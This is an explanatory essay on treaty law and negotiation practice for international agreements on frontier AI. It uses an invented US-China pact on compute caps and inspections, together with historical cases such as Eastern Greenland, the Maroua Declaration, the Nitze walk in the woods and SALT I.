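# Who can negotiate, approve and carry out international agreements on frontier AI

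## What steps lead from a negotiation to a rule that AI laboratories must follow?

International agreements on frontier AI are agreements between governments about how laboratories may train, test and use the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laboratories, most of them private companies, do not sign these agreements. A government that accepts a limit must therefore take two steps, and the limit can fail at either. It must commit to the limit in a form other states can rely on, and then make its own companies and agencies comply. International law governs the first step, and domestic law governs the second.

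Most of the international rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It covers any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called.

An invented agreement makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose that the United States and China negotiate a text with four clauses:

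- (a) each government notifies the other of serious AI incidents;
- (b) the two governments exchange methods for testing models;
- (c) neither country allows anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into the training;
- (d) each side may inspect the other's large data centres.

Officials could carry out most of clauses (a) and (b) themselves. Clauses (c) and (d) extend to companies, and perhaps to military sites, so they need more people to agree and more law to work.

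### From instructions to a signed text

First, each country's head of government, usually together with the ministries concerned, gives its negotiators a mandate that sets out what they may discuss, offer, accept and disclose. The Vienna Convention does not require a mandate, and the other side may never see it. If the American mandate does not cover clause (c), the US delegation can listen to a Chinese proposal on inspections but cannot respond to it. Either the negotiators drop the clause or the US delegation asks for new instructions.

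Negotiators also need authority that the other side can check. They can show it with a document called full powers, in which the competent authority of a state names a person to negotiate, to settle the text or to express the state's consent to be bound. The document may cover only some of these acts, so a delegate may have the power to settle a treaty's wording but not to commit the country to it.

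Two delegations adopt a text when both consent to it. A large conference can adopt one by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The delegations then authenticate the text, for example by initialling it, and after that neither can change the wording alone. A US-China agreement would presumably be written in English and Chinese, and under Article 33 both versions would carry equal authority unless the parties chose one to prevail. A loose translation of "training" or "data centre" could therefore cause a dispute years later. If the delegations cannot agree on a text, they have nothing to sign, but they can still cut (c) and (d) and keep the rest.

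The negotiating states choose whether signing a treaty binds them immediately. Under Article 12, signature does so if the treaty provides for this or if the negotiating states otherwise showed that they intended it. Under Article 14, a state that has signed is bound only once it ratifies the treaty, a later act that confirms its consent. States can also bind themselves by exchanging documents, such as diplomatic notes, and this simpler method might suit clauses (a) and (b).

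A state that signs subject to ratification must still, under Article 18, refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty. It is arguable how far this duty would extend under the four clauses. One training run slightly above the cap would hardly defeat the agreement, while a government programme to move chips into hidden sites before inspections began probably would. A state can also easily end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party.

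### From signature to enforcement

The text now goes to whoever must approve it at home. In the United States that may be the Senate, both houses of Congress or the president alone, depending on the form of the agreement. If they refuse, the state does not ratify. This breaks no commitment, because apart from Article 18 the state had not yet taken on any obligations under the agreement. The United States signed the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* itself on 24 April 1970 but never ratified it, according to the United Nations' list of parties.

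Approvers may prefer to change the text rather than reject it. Under Article 17, a state whose legislature likes clauses (a) and (b) but dislikes (d) can consent to part of the treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other states agree. A state can also try to exclude or modify a provision for itself by making a statement called a reservation. But if only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented on the understanding that all would apply the whole of it, a reservation needs every party's acceptance under Article 20. If the Senate exempted military data centres from clause (d), the exemption would need China's agreement, and the negotiators might have to start again.

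Ratification comes after approval. In the Convention, ratification is an act between states, which the executive performs by exchanging documents with the other party, depositing one with an agreed custodian or sending a notification. If a president has the Senate's approval but never takes this step, the country remains outside the treaty. People often say that a parliament or senate "ratifies" a treaty when they mean that it approves the treaty.

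A treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force. They may choose the date and the conditions. If they choose none, the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented, so if China ratified and the United States did not, none of the four clauses would be in force for either. In the meantime, the two governments could agree under Article 25 to apply part of the treaty provisionally. Clause (a) might then operate within days of signature, although either side could end provisional application by notifying the other that it did not intend to join the treaty.

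Once the treaty enters into force, it binds the two states, but usually not yet a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Implementing legislation has to turn clause (c) into a prohibition with a threshold, a reporting duty and a penalty, and clause (d) into a right of entry that applies even when the owner objects. A regulator may already hold some of these powers. If the rest are not enacted, a company can lawfully exceed the cap and put its government in breach of the treaty, and under Article 27 that government cannot use its own law as a justification.

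Inspectors must then use the powers to find the training run, and a regulator or court must be able to stop it or punish the laboratory. If they lack staff or access, the rule goes unenforced, and the other state can complain only to the government that made the promise. A treaty normally covers the whole territory of each party, but under Article 34 it creates no obligation for a third state without that state's consent. Clause (d) would not cover a data centre that an American company ran in the Gulf unless the host country accepted inspections in writing, even if the United States could still apply its own law to the company.

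### Whose act commits a state

Under Article 7, the head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister can perform every act in making a treaty without showing full powers. An ambassador may adopt the text of a treaty with the host country but needs further authority to consent to it. A state's accredited delegates to a conference or an international organisation may likewise adopt a text there.

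The list does not include finance or defence ministers. It also omits commerce and technology ministers, national security advisers and the heads of AI safety institutes, who together would probably know the most about the four clauses. A US treasury secretary or a Chinese vice-premier could lead the talks and even sign the agreement, but would need full powers to do so, unless the two states' practice or other circumstances showed that both did not intend to require them.

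If an official signs without such authority, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it. A defence minister who agreed to clause (d) on the margins of a summit would not have committed the country. The article does not prescribe a form for the confirmation, so a government that wanted to disown the signature would be wise to do so quickly and in writing.

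A harder case is an official who has authority but uses it in breach of domestic rules on who may conclude treaties. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state can escape its consent on that ground only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and according to normal practice.

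Article 47 covers restrictions on a particular representative's authority to consent to a treaty. If Washington tells its delegate to accept the compute cap only with a five-year limit, and the delegate, who holds valid full powers, accepts it without one, the United States has still consented unless it notified China of the restriction beforehand. Governments have good bargaining reasons to keep such instructions secret, but they lose the protection of this article if they do.

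### Eastern Greenland and Cameroon v. Nigeria

Courts have held governments to promises made with little formality. In July 1919 the Danish minister in Christiania, now Oslo, told the Norwegian foreign minister, Ihlen, that Denmark wanted the interested powers to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland and would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen. Ihlen promised to have the question examined. Eight days later he replied that Norway "would not make any difficulties" when the matter was settled. He recorded the exchange in his own minute, and the two states signed nothing.

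In 1931 Norway proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world court. The 1933 judgment, reproduced in the case-law database WorldCourts, went against Norway by twelve votes to two. The judges did not read Ihlen's reply as recognition of an existing Danish title, but they considered it "beyond all dispute" that a country is bound by such a reply when its foreign minister gives it on behalf of his government, in response to a foreign diplomat's request, on a question within his province. Norway objected that it had not known Denmark would extend its trade monopoly to the whole island. The Court answered that Norway could have foreseen this and that the promise was unconditional.

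Judge Anzilotti dissented on other grounds but went further than the Court on this point. He knew of no rule that such agreements must be in writing. In his opinion, Denmark did not have to consider whether the Norwegian constitution allowed Ihlen to answer as he did, because Ihlen had a duty to obtain any consent he needed before he spoke. The ruling is limited because it concerned a definite answer to a definite request, and because the Court had other grounds against Norway, including earlier treaties that described Greenland as Danish. Still, a foreign minister who answered a formal Chinese request by promising to "make no difficulties" about clause (d) would take a real legal risk.

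The second case concerned the maritime boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria, which their heads of state extended by signing the Maroua Declaration on 1 June 1975. Nigeria later argued that the Declaration was invalid because Nigeria's Supreme Military Council, which had to carry out or approve executive acts under the constitution of the time, had never ratified it. It said that Cameroon knew this or should have known it, because states normally follow constitutional changes in neighbouring countries. Nigeria also relied on a letter of August 1974 in which its head of state had told his Cameroonian counterpart that a joint commission's views "must be subject to the agreement of the two Governments".

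The International Court of Justice, in *Land and Maritime Boundary* (2002), rejected each point. States can decide whether a treaty takes effect on signature or only after ratification, and the Court found that this one took effect on signature. It agreed with Nigeria that rules about who may sign treaties are of fundamental importance. But it held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest "unless at least properly publicized", particularly because heads of state can represent their country without full powers. It also held that states have no general duty to keep up with constitutional developments in other countries. The Court did not regard the 1974 letter as a specific warning. It noted that the two countries had corrected an error in the Declaration in July 1975 and that Nigeria did not claim to have contested the Declaration before 1977.

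An American president who signed clause (c) with immediate effect could put the United States in much the same position. It would help the United States that the Senate's role is set out in a published constitution, but presidents also make many binding agreements without the Senate, and China could say in good faith that it had taken this for one of them. The safe course is to write "subject to ratification" into the text. Some states have also given a general warning that a representative's signature alone does not commit them, as Costa Rica and Guatemala did in reservations to the Vienna Convention.

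### Which states these rules cover

The United Nations counts 118 parties to the Convention. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, also lists Seychelles, which acceded in May 2026. The parties include China (since 1997), the United Kingdom, Russia, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands. France, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list, and the United States is listed only as a signatory.

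Customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law, would therefore govern the four-clause agreement instead of the Convention itself. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a short guide from the International Trade Centre, calls the Convention a codification of established custom, which is a broad claim for so long a text. The International Court of Justice was more specific in the Nigerian case. It found that custom matches the Convention on what counts as a treaty and on states' freedom to choose between signature and ratification.

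The Court made no such express finding about Article 46. But under Article 4 the Convention does not apply to earlier treaties, and the Maroua Declaration dates from 1975, before the Convention came into force in 1980 and Cameroon joined in 1991. The Court's use of Articles 7 and 46 therefore makes most sense if it took them to state customary law as well. The practical weakness for Washington and Beijing is that neither could use Article 66, which provides for the settlement of disputes about invalid consent, to force the other before a court or a conciliation commission. China made a reservation to that article, and the United States never accepted it.

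### Binding agreements and political commitments

Governments can also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding, which lawyers call political commitments or non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service, in *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), reports that the United States described them to the UN's International Law Commission as a flexible way to record shared understandings with few procedural requirements. They do not need ratification, and the Convention's rules on full powers, conduct after signature and domestic law do not apply to them. A government that breaks such a commitment does not breach international law.

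A document's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. The International Court of Justice held that the Maroua Declaration was binding, as was the earlier Yaoundé II Declaration of 1971, which Nigeria had dismissed as merely the record of a meeting. Negotiators who want a political commitment should therefore state in the text that it creates no legal obligations, especially if a president or foreign minister will sign it.

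Even a non-binding promise sometimes has to go to the legislature. A 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act requires the US Secretary of State to send Congress each month the texts of non-binding instruments that are likely to affect foreign policy significantly. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can extend this requirement to other non-binding instruments by writing to the Secretary. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee did so for arrangements with El Salvador on the detention of people removed from the United States, and the Secretary later submitted the diplomatic notes. The Act exempts instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding between two defence ministries about clause (d) might never reach Congress by this route.

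For the four clauses the choice of form matters to different degrees.

| Clause | Political commitment | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Notice of incidents | Can start at once, for incidents that officials already know about. A missing notice costs goodwill. | Makes a missing notice a breach, which a secrecy law at home does not excuse. Officials still need a way to learn of incidents inside companies. |
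| (b) Exchange of testing methods | Suits the task well. Agencies can share what they own, but cannot override trade secrets or classification. | Adds a claim if one side stops sharing, and otherwise little. |
| (c) Cap on training compute | Can announce a common threshold, which each government then asks its laboratories to respect. | Gives each state a legal claim if the other allows a larger run. Stopping the run still takes domestic law. |
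| (d) Inspection of data centres | Can arrange visits by invitation, with the owner's consent. | Obliges each state to provide access. An unwilling owner must open the doors only if domestic law requires it. |

The parties could use different forms for different parts of the package. They could begin (a) and (b) as a political commitment and put (c) and (d) in a treaty that awaits domestic approval. If the treaty failed, the two governments could continue exchanging notices, but neither would have any legal claim against the other over the size of a training run.

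## How much freedom should negotiators be given?

A government usually decides before talks begin whether it wants a treaty or only a political commitment, and tells its negotiators in their mandate. The European Union has a formal procedure for issuing mandates, which it calls negotiating directives, while a president may sign a secret memorandum.

A complete mandate would list the subjects negotiators may discuss, their opening and fallback positions, and their red lines. It would also state what secret information they may disclose and whether they may accept a text or must refer it to their government. The table gives invented instructions to a US delegation negotiating the four-clause agreement. FLOP is the unit of training compute, and 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

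| Part of the mandate | Invented instruction |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | Discuss clauses (a) to (d). Do not discuss export controls on chips. |
| Opening and fallback | Propose a cap of 1e27 FLOP. Go down to 3e26 if China accepts inspections. |
| Red lines | Accept no inspection of military sites. |
| Disclosure | Describe the government's test methods. Do not reveal any company's test results. |
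| Authority over the text | Settle clauses (a) and (b). Refer (c) and (d) to Washington. |

Real mandates can be much less detailed. In November 1981, two weeks before talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles began, President Reagan set the American position in a one-page directive, the White House's *Theater Nuclear Forces* (1981). The United States would cancel the missiles it planned to deploy in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled the comparable ones it already had. Reagan gave no fallback position and left the detailed instructions to an interagency group.

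Peter Swiers, then at the State Department, recalled those instructions in an oral history included in *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), published by ADST, an American association that interviews former diplomats. As he remembered it, the delegation was at first only to make the proposal and go home if Moscow refused. Someone then added that the negotiators should also listen to the Soviet reply, and Swiers thought this phrase mattered a great deal because it kept the talks going.

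### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They bargain with foreign governments at one table, and at the other with the people at home whose support they need. In Putnam's terms, a country's win-set is the set of all agreements that the people at home would accept in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

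Putnam used "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic decision needed for an agreement to work, including a decision by a ministry, an army or a trade union to cooperate. Authoritarian governments therefore also have a win-set, the range of agreements that would be accepted at home.

He also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it means to keep the promise but cannot get the approval it needs. An example of the second came in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The other side may find the two hard to tell apart, and a government that has changed its mind has a reason to blame its legislature.

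Putnam, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that a small win-set (the range of agreements that would be ratified at home) can be an advantage in bargaining. A negotiator who can credibly say "my legislature would never accept that" is harder to push into concessions. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that a treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But a smaller win-set also makes it more likely that the two sides will find no agreement both can ratify, or that negotiators will sign one that later fails at home.

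### A training cap in numbers

Suppose that State A's executive would accept any cap on training compute from 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP, and that State B would accept nothing above 3e26. The two delegations can agree on any figure from 1e26 to 3e26. But State A's senators worry that a low cap would hold back their country's laboratories. Suppose all 100 of them vote, and they are ranked by the lowest cap each would accept, from lowest to highest. If approval takes two thirds, the cap must be acceptable to the 67th senator, whereas a simple majority requires only the 51st.

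| Approval needed in State A | Lowest cap that passes | Caps both states can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | 1e26 | 1e26 to 3e26 |
| Executive and a simple majority | 2e26 | 2e26 to 3e26 |
| Executive and two thirds | 5e26 | None |

If agreements need only a simple majority in State A's legislature, the need for approval helps State A's negotiators. They can truthfully tell State B that the legislature would reject any cap below 2e26, which rules out the figures State A likes least. A two-thirds requirement would leave no cap that both sides could accept, however skilful the negotiators are.

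Poorly chosen instructions can do similar damage. Suppose that a simple majority is enough, but cautious ministries forbid State A's delegation to go below 4e26. The talks fail, although both countries would have approved 2.5e26. Putnam warned that when people at home disagree about which deal is best, binding instructions may exclude agreements that both countries would ratify. He also noted that if each department sets the position on the issue it cares about most, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. In the Law of the Sea talks, for example, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining.

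Too much optimism about the legislature is also harmful. If State A's delegation believes that 2e26 will pass when the decisive senator needs at least 5e26, it may sign at 2.5e26. State B might then cancel a large training run before State A's legislature rejects the agreement. State A would have defected involuntarily, and State B would probably ask for more next time.

The cap is the only issue in the table, but a senator who needs 5e26 might accept 3e26 if clause (d) allowed inspectors to check that State B was complying. Putnam based his model on a similar package deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. In each country, a minority within the government already wanted the policy, and the other countries' promises helped that minority win. A mandate that keeps the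 four clauses separate would rule out such trades.

### How well the model holds up

Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor, not yet a theory. He drew it partly from the Bonn summit, so that summit cannot independently test it. He and other scholars applied it to more cases in UC Press's *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, including lending by the International Monetary Fund and US-Japanese talks on semiconductors. Case studies can show that domestic politics shaped a deal, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a tight constraint wins concessions and how often it makes the talks fail.

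Negotiators seldom know the win-sets. Putnam pointed out that, if they did, they would never submit an agreement that was going to fail. He also found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other countries. A negotiator can therefore exaggerate the opposition at home, and the other side can seek a better offer by pretending to doubt that a deal will pass. Outside observers have the same problem. If they infer a country's win-set from what it finally approved, the model can explain almost any result.

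The basic model also assumes a single negotiator with no views of his own. Putnam relaxed this assumption, using Woodrow Wilson as his example. On the evidence Putnam considered best, about 80 per cent of the Senate would have approved the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted them, but Wilson refused. Similarly, a president who dislikes a cap on AI compute can stop it even if the Senate and China would both agree to it.

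Putnam thought that foreign pressure could strengthen those at home who already favoured a deal, but he admitted that its effects were hard to predict. Leonard Schoppa, in a 1993 article that Iida (1996) cites in *Involuntary defection in two-level games*, examined why American pressure on Japan succeeded in some cases and not in others. An American delegation should not assume that pressing Beijing publicly over clause (d) would help Chinese officials who want inspections, since Putnam expected a backlash to be more likely when the pressure comes from a country that the public regards as an adversary.

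### The walk in the woods

The missile talks for which Reagan wrote his one-page directive are the classic case of negotiators exceeding their instructions. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to seek an arms agreement and, if that failed, to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983. Of these, 108 would be Pershing IIs, fast and very accurate ballistic missiles. The other 464 would be slower cruise missiles.

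Paul Nitze, a veteran of the earlier SALT talks, led the American delegation in Geneva, and the diplomat Yuli Kvitsinsky led the Soviet one. The talks soon stalled. Moscow rejected Reagan's "zero option", under which neither side would have intermediate-range missiles, and Washington refused Moscow's demand to count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side.

Nitze feared that public opposition in Europe would stop the deployment and cost the United States its leverage. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he believed the president had authorised him to explore "any possibility of significant movement". He prepared four papers without clearing them with the White House or the State Department. One explained why the two sides needed a package, and another set out assumptions, the first being that Moscow would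 not accept the zero option. The third listed possible concessions, and the fourth listed fifteen elements of a compromise.

In July 1982 (the 16th according to Time, the 17th according to the biography), Nitze and Kvitsinsky went for a walk in the woods near Geneva. Nitze handed over his papers, and Kvitsinsky read them and commented. Thomas Graham, who represented the US arms control agency on the delegation, told ADST that under the package the United States would deploy cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs, the Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s to an equal number, and British and French weapons would not count.

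Nitze phoned Eugene Rostow, the head of the arms control agency, and then flew to Washington, where he went through the papers with the national security adviser, William Clark, on 27 July. Two days later Richard Boverie, of the National Security Council staff, wrote to Clark that the idea might produce early movement if the president were willing to abandon his existing guidance. But he also wrote that Nitze had gone "far beyond his instructions", that other officials might follow his example, and that the zero option might have lost its force with the Soviets.

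In Graham's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first supported the deal, and Reagan was inclined to accept it. Then Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who had been out of town, persuaded Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to ask for a second meeting and oppose the deal. Graham gave this account in 2001, but Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* also gives Perle and Weinberger the main role.

Swiers gave better reasons for the refusal than Perle's hostility to arms control. Inspectors could not easily count mobile missiles that the Soviet Union might hide or still be producing, but if the limit was zero, a single sighting would prove a violation. The United States had also insisted that European governments commit themselves to the zero option. A few years earlier, President Carter had embarrassed the West German chancellor by dropping a plan for neutron weapons that the chancellor had reluctantly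 backed, and Swiers did not want Washington to embarrass its allies that way again.

Reagan gave his decision on 15 September in a second directive, the White House's *Private INF Exchange* (1982). The United States would keep pressing for zero and would not accept a deal in which the Soviet Union kept fast SS-20s while the United States gave up the Pershing II. This put in writing a clear limit that his negotiator had crossed two months earlier. Reagan left the private channel open, but if Moscow continued to reject zero, it would have to propose an alternative.

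Moscow rejected the package as well. According to *Time*, the Kremlin probably expected to do better by holding out for no American missiles at all. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel talks on long-range weapons, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviet refusal came first. Graham remembered only that neither man raised the deal when they met again in Geneva.

### Freedom to explore and freedom to commit

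The case for giving negotiators wide discretion is that Nitze's private approach produced a package that senior officials had to consider seriously, after eight months of formal talks had produced nothing. The package bound neither country, since he and Kvitsinsky signed nothing. In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim agreement that also stopped short of eliminating the missiles, although, unlike Nitze's package, it kept some Pershing IIs.

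Washington's reaction also shows that overly tight instructions can make a delegation less useful to its own government by preventing it from asking questions about an offer. The Washington Post (1983) reported that Nitze returned to Geneva that September with strict limits on informal bargaining. When Kvitsinsky floated a new Soviet plan in November, Nitze had to ask a visiting senator, Gary Hart, to help explore its details.

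On the other side, Nitze had signalled that the United States might settle for less than the zero option before the president had decided that it would, and he had not tested the package with the allies or with the officials who would have to verify it. Rowny believed that giving up the Pershing II would have ruled out a satisfactory agreement. The 1987 agreement to eliminate the whole class of missiles is weaker support for his view than it seems, because ADST credits it largely to allied unity, Soviet worry about the Pershing IIs and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, which nobody could have counted on in 1982. More freedom for Nitze alone would probably not have saved the 1982 deal, because Moscow also refused it.

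A later episode shows how the other side can exploit a private channel. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* recounts that in November 1983 Kvitsinsky asked Nitze to meet him in Geneva's Botanic Garden. Acting "under instructions", he said Moscow would accept equal cuts of 572 if Washington proposed them. Washington declined. The next day, Time reports, Soviet ambassadors in five allied capitals delivered letters presenting a version of the idea as Nitze's own proposal.

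On balance, it seems best to let negotiators explore ideas widely but give them little freedom to commit their governments. They could discuss ideas outside the mandate if they label them as personal, keep a written record of who proposed what, and report to their capital at once. They would refer any text that crosses a red line to their government for a decision. Article 12 of the Vienna Convention already lets a delegate sign *ad referendum*, which means the signature counts in full only if the government later confirms it.

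The case also shows that a government should find out early who can block a deal. Officials in Washington, allied interests and the Kremlin stopped Nitze's package before the Senate had to consider it. For clause (d), defence ministries and the countries that host American data centres may matter well before any legislature votes.

### What is different about AI

A Pershing II missile's range stayed the same throughout the talks, but a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models over time, because laboratories find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two thirds during a year of talks, a cap of 3e26 operations would by the end allow models that had needed 9e26 at the start. A mandate should therefore state what the cap is meant to prevent as well as give a number. It could also let the delegation adjust the cap within set limits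 or require new instructions every few months.

Missile negotiators also received new instructions during talks. In September 1982, Reagan supplemented three earlier directives on long-range weapons with the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations*. He was concerned about spare missiles, which the Soviet Union could hold in reserve and deploy quickly if a treaty ended. Chips in storage would raise a similar problem for clauses (c) and (d).

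Definitions may matter as much as the number. Nitze insisted on limiting missiles by range rather than location, because a limit that applied only in Europe would have let the Soviet Union keep its SS-20s by moving them east of the Urals. The equivalent for clause (c) is the definition of a training run. It might include only the first, largest stage of training, or also later training of the same model and the compute that other models use to produce its training data. A delegate could hold firm at 3e26 and still lose most of the limit's effect by accepting a definition that lets laboratories split one run into several. The delegation needs technical staff, and the few definitions that decide who is covered should be red lines.

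The third difference is that private firms hold much of the evidence. In 1982 each government owned the missiles it was negotiating about. An American delegation might not know whether a cap of 3e26 would stop the next model from a US laboratory, and it might not be free to tell China even if it knew. To disclose the information, it would need the companies' permission as well as its own government's, unless the government had a legal power to obtain and share it.

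Those companies would also try to influence the mandate. Putnam expected groups that bear concentrated costs to have special influence over approval, and if officials ask a laboratory what cap would be workable, it has an obvious reason to suggest a high one. He also described a 1974 US trade law that guaranteed negotiators a yes-or-no vote in Congress and set up private-sector committees to advise them. The committees confronted industries with the consequences of their own demands. A similar committee of laboratories could warn an AI delegation early about clauses that would be rejected at home. The government would still need its own experts to check the laboratories' claims, and it would have to decide how much of its fallback position to show them.

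## Who negotiated and approved nuclear arms control agreements?

Nuclear negotiators had to satisfy their own armed forces as well as the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin offered a theory that made this seem natural. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it came, or reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. An agreement did not have to reduce the number of weapons. Two countries might both be safer with more submarine missiles, for example, if those missiles could survive a surprise attack and so gave neither side a reason to strike first. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, similarly describes arms control as extending traditional strategy towards collaboration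 with potential enemies.

Treating limits on weapons as choices about strategy gave generals a reason to take part and a respectable ground for objecting, because the officers who write war plans are the obvious people to ask how a limit would affect them. In Washington the same officials often worked on both weapons and limits. Raymond Garthoff, who handled arms control at the State Department in the 1960s, joked that he spent his mornings arming and his afternoons disarming. He recalled in the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998) that he represented his department on committees where the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also had seats.

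*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, says his ideas arguably provided the intellectual basis for the first US-Soviet arms limits in 1972. It also objects that the United States wanted to be able to coerce its opponents, an aim that often conflicted with its pursuit of stability. A general who didn't share Schelling's reasons could still support a treaty because it constrained the Soviet Union more than his own forces.

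### The two channels of SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, grew out of an American worry about missile defences. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told a Soviet diplomat over lunch in January 1964 that both countries could give up large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, according to an account published by PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute. He said an American system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow and regarded defence as moral and offence as immoral. It slowly became willing to discuss limits on defences, and the two countries compromised by agreeing to negotiate on defensive and offensive weapons together.

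On the day Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet foreign ministry said it was willing to talk. Nixon first ordered a long review of strategy and verification (Russian Life, 2007), and the talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor at the arms control agency, led the US delegation throughout. Paul Nitze represented the Defense Department, and Lieutenant General Royal Allison represented the Joint Chiefs. The Soviet negotiators included Vladimir Semyonov, a deputy foreign minister, and General Nikolai Ogarkov of the Soviet General Staff.

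Smith had little freedom. Tal's *SALT Begins* notes that he had to clear his statements with Washington during the first round. Meanwhile Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was discussing the same subjects privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

By early 1971 the delegations were stuck because Moscow wanted to settle missile defences first, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise, which the two governments announced on 20 May. The governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and agree on some measures to limit offensive weapons at the same time. Smith learned of the compromise only shortly before the public did.

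The formula did not settle whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines. On a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, Kissinger got Soviet agreement to include them, although the ceilings on them were high. At the Moscow summit the following month, Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet leaders resolved the last disputes while the delegations drafted the text in Helsinki. Smith's team flew to Moscow for the signing on 26 May.

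The back channel broke a deadlock that the delegations had failed to break, and the men using it could speak for their leaders. But Kissinger had left out the officials best able to notice an ambiguous term. A cap on training compute negotiated this way could leave it unclear what counts as a training run.

### What Soviet diplomats did not know

The journalist John Newhouse reported in *Cold Dawn*, his 1973 history of the SALT talks, that General Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and told him there was no need to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation. Ogarkov said such matters were for the military.

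Newhouse's account is second-hand, but Dobrynin later described much the same division of knowledge. He told a conference of former officials, in a transcript held by the National Security Archive, that Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons and used the American ones. In his telegrams he called a Soviet bomber the Backfire, its NATO name. He remembered officers explaining to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, how a missile could fly without a propeller. He once asked whether the diplomats involved in the talks could visit a factory or an airfield, and was told no. In another transcript from the archive, a Soviet participant said that not even the top ambassadors knew the country's military doctrine.

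Dobrynin said that the soldiers and diplomats on the team in Geneva worked well together, and that a high-level commission in Moscow helped bring the ministries' views together. But military officers developed the Soviet positions, and a diplomat who was told that one missile was equivalent to five of another kind had no way to argue. The armed forces therefore shaped the Soviet offer before the Americans heard it.

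By the late 1980s, the Soviet military was taking part directly in arms control negotiations. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one arms control working group lists Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, first among the Soviet participants. Nitze led the American side. In a second *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze pressed for a limit of 3,300 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. He cited the coming ratification process as one reason and pointed out that Akhromeyev had already said the Soviet Union would not exceed that number. Because Akhromeyev took part in the talks, the Americans could ask the Soviets to commit in writing to what he had said about their military plans.

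### One package, two kinds of approval

Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow and submitted them to Congress under different procedures. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date and limited each country's missile defences to two sites. It went to the Senate, which approved it 88 to 2 on 3 August 1972.

The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. A 1961 statute allowed a president to limit the armed forces only by treaty or with legislation, so Nixon could not put the freeze into effect on his own. He submitted it to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, an ordinary law that needs a simple majority in each. The Senate approved the resolution by 88 to 2 on 14 September, and the House of Representatives agreed to the final text by 307 to 4 on 25 September. The Senate vote was well above the two-thirds majority required for a treaty, so Nixon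 had no need to avoid that rule. The joint resolution suited a temporary measure that the two governments meant to replace with a treaty.

The resolution also urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower ceilings than the Soviet Union. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines and the United States 710, and it left the Soviet Union ahead in land-based missiles as well. The administration argued that American bombers and multiple-warhead missiles, which the agreement did not limit, made up the difference. Senator Henry Jackson was unconvinced, and he won a vote of 56 to 35 for the amendment on future ceilings. The amendment did not change the text agreed with Moscow, but it narrowed the mandate for SALT II, which eventually set equal overall ceilings.

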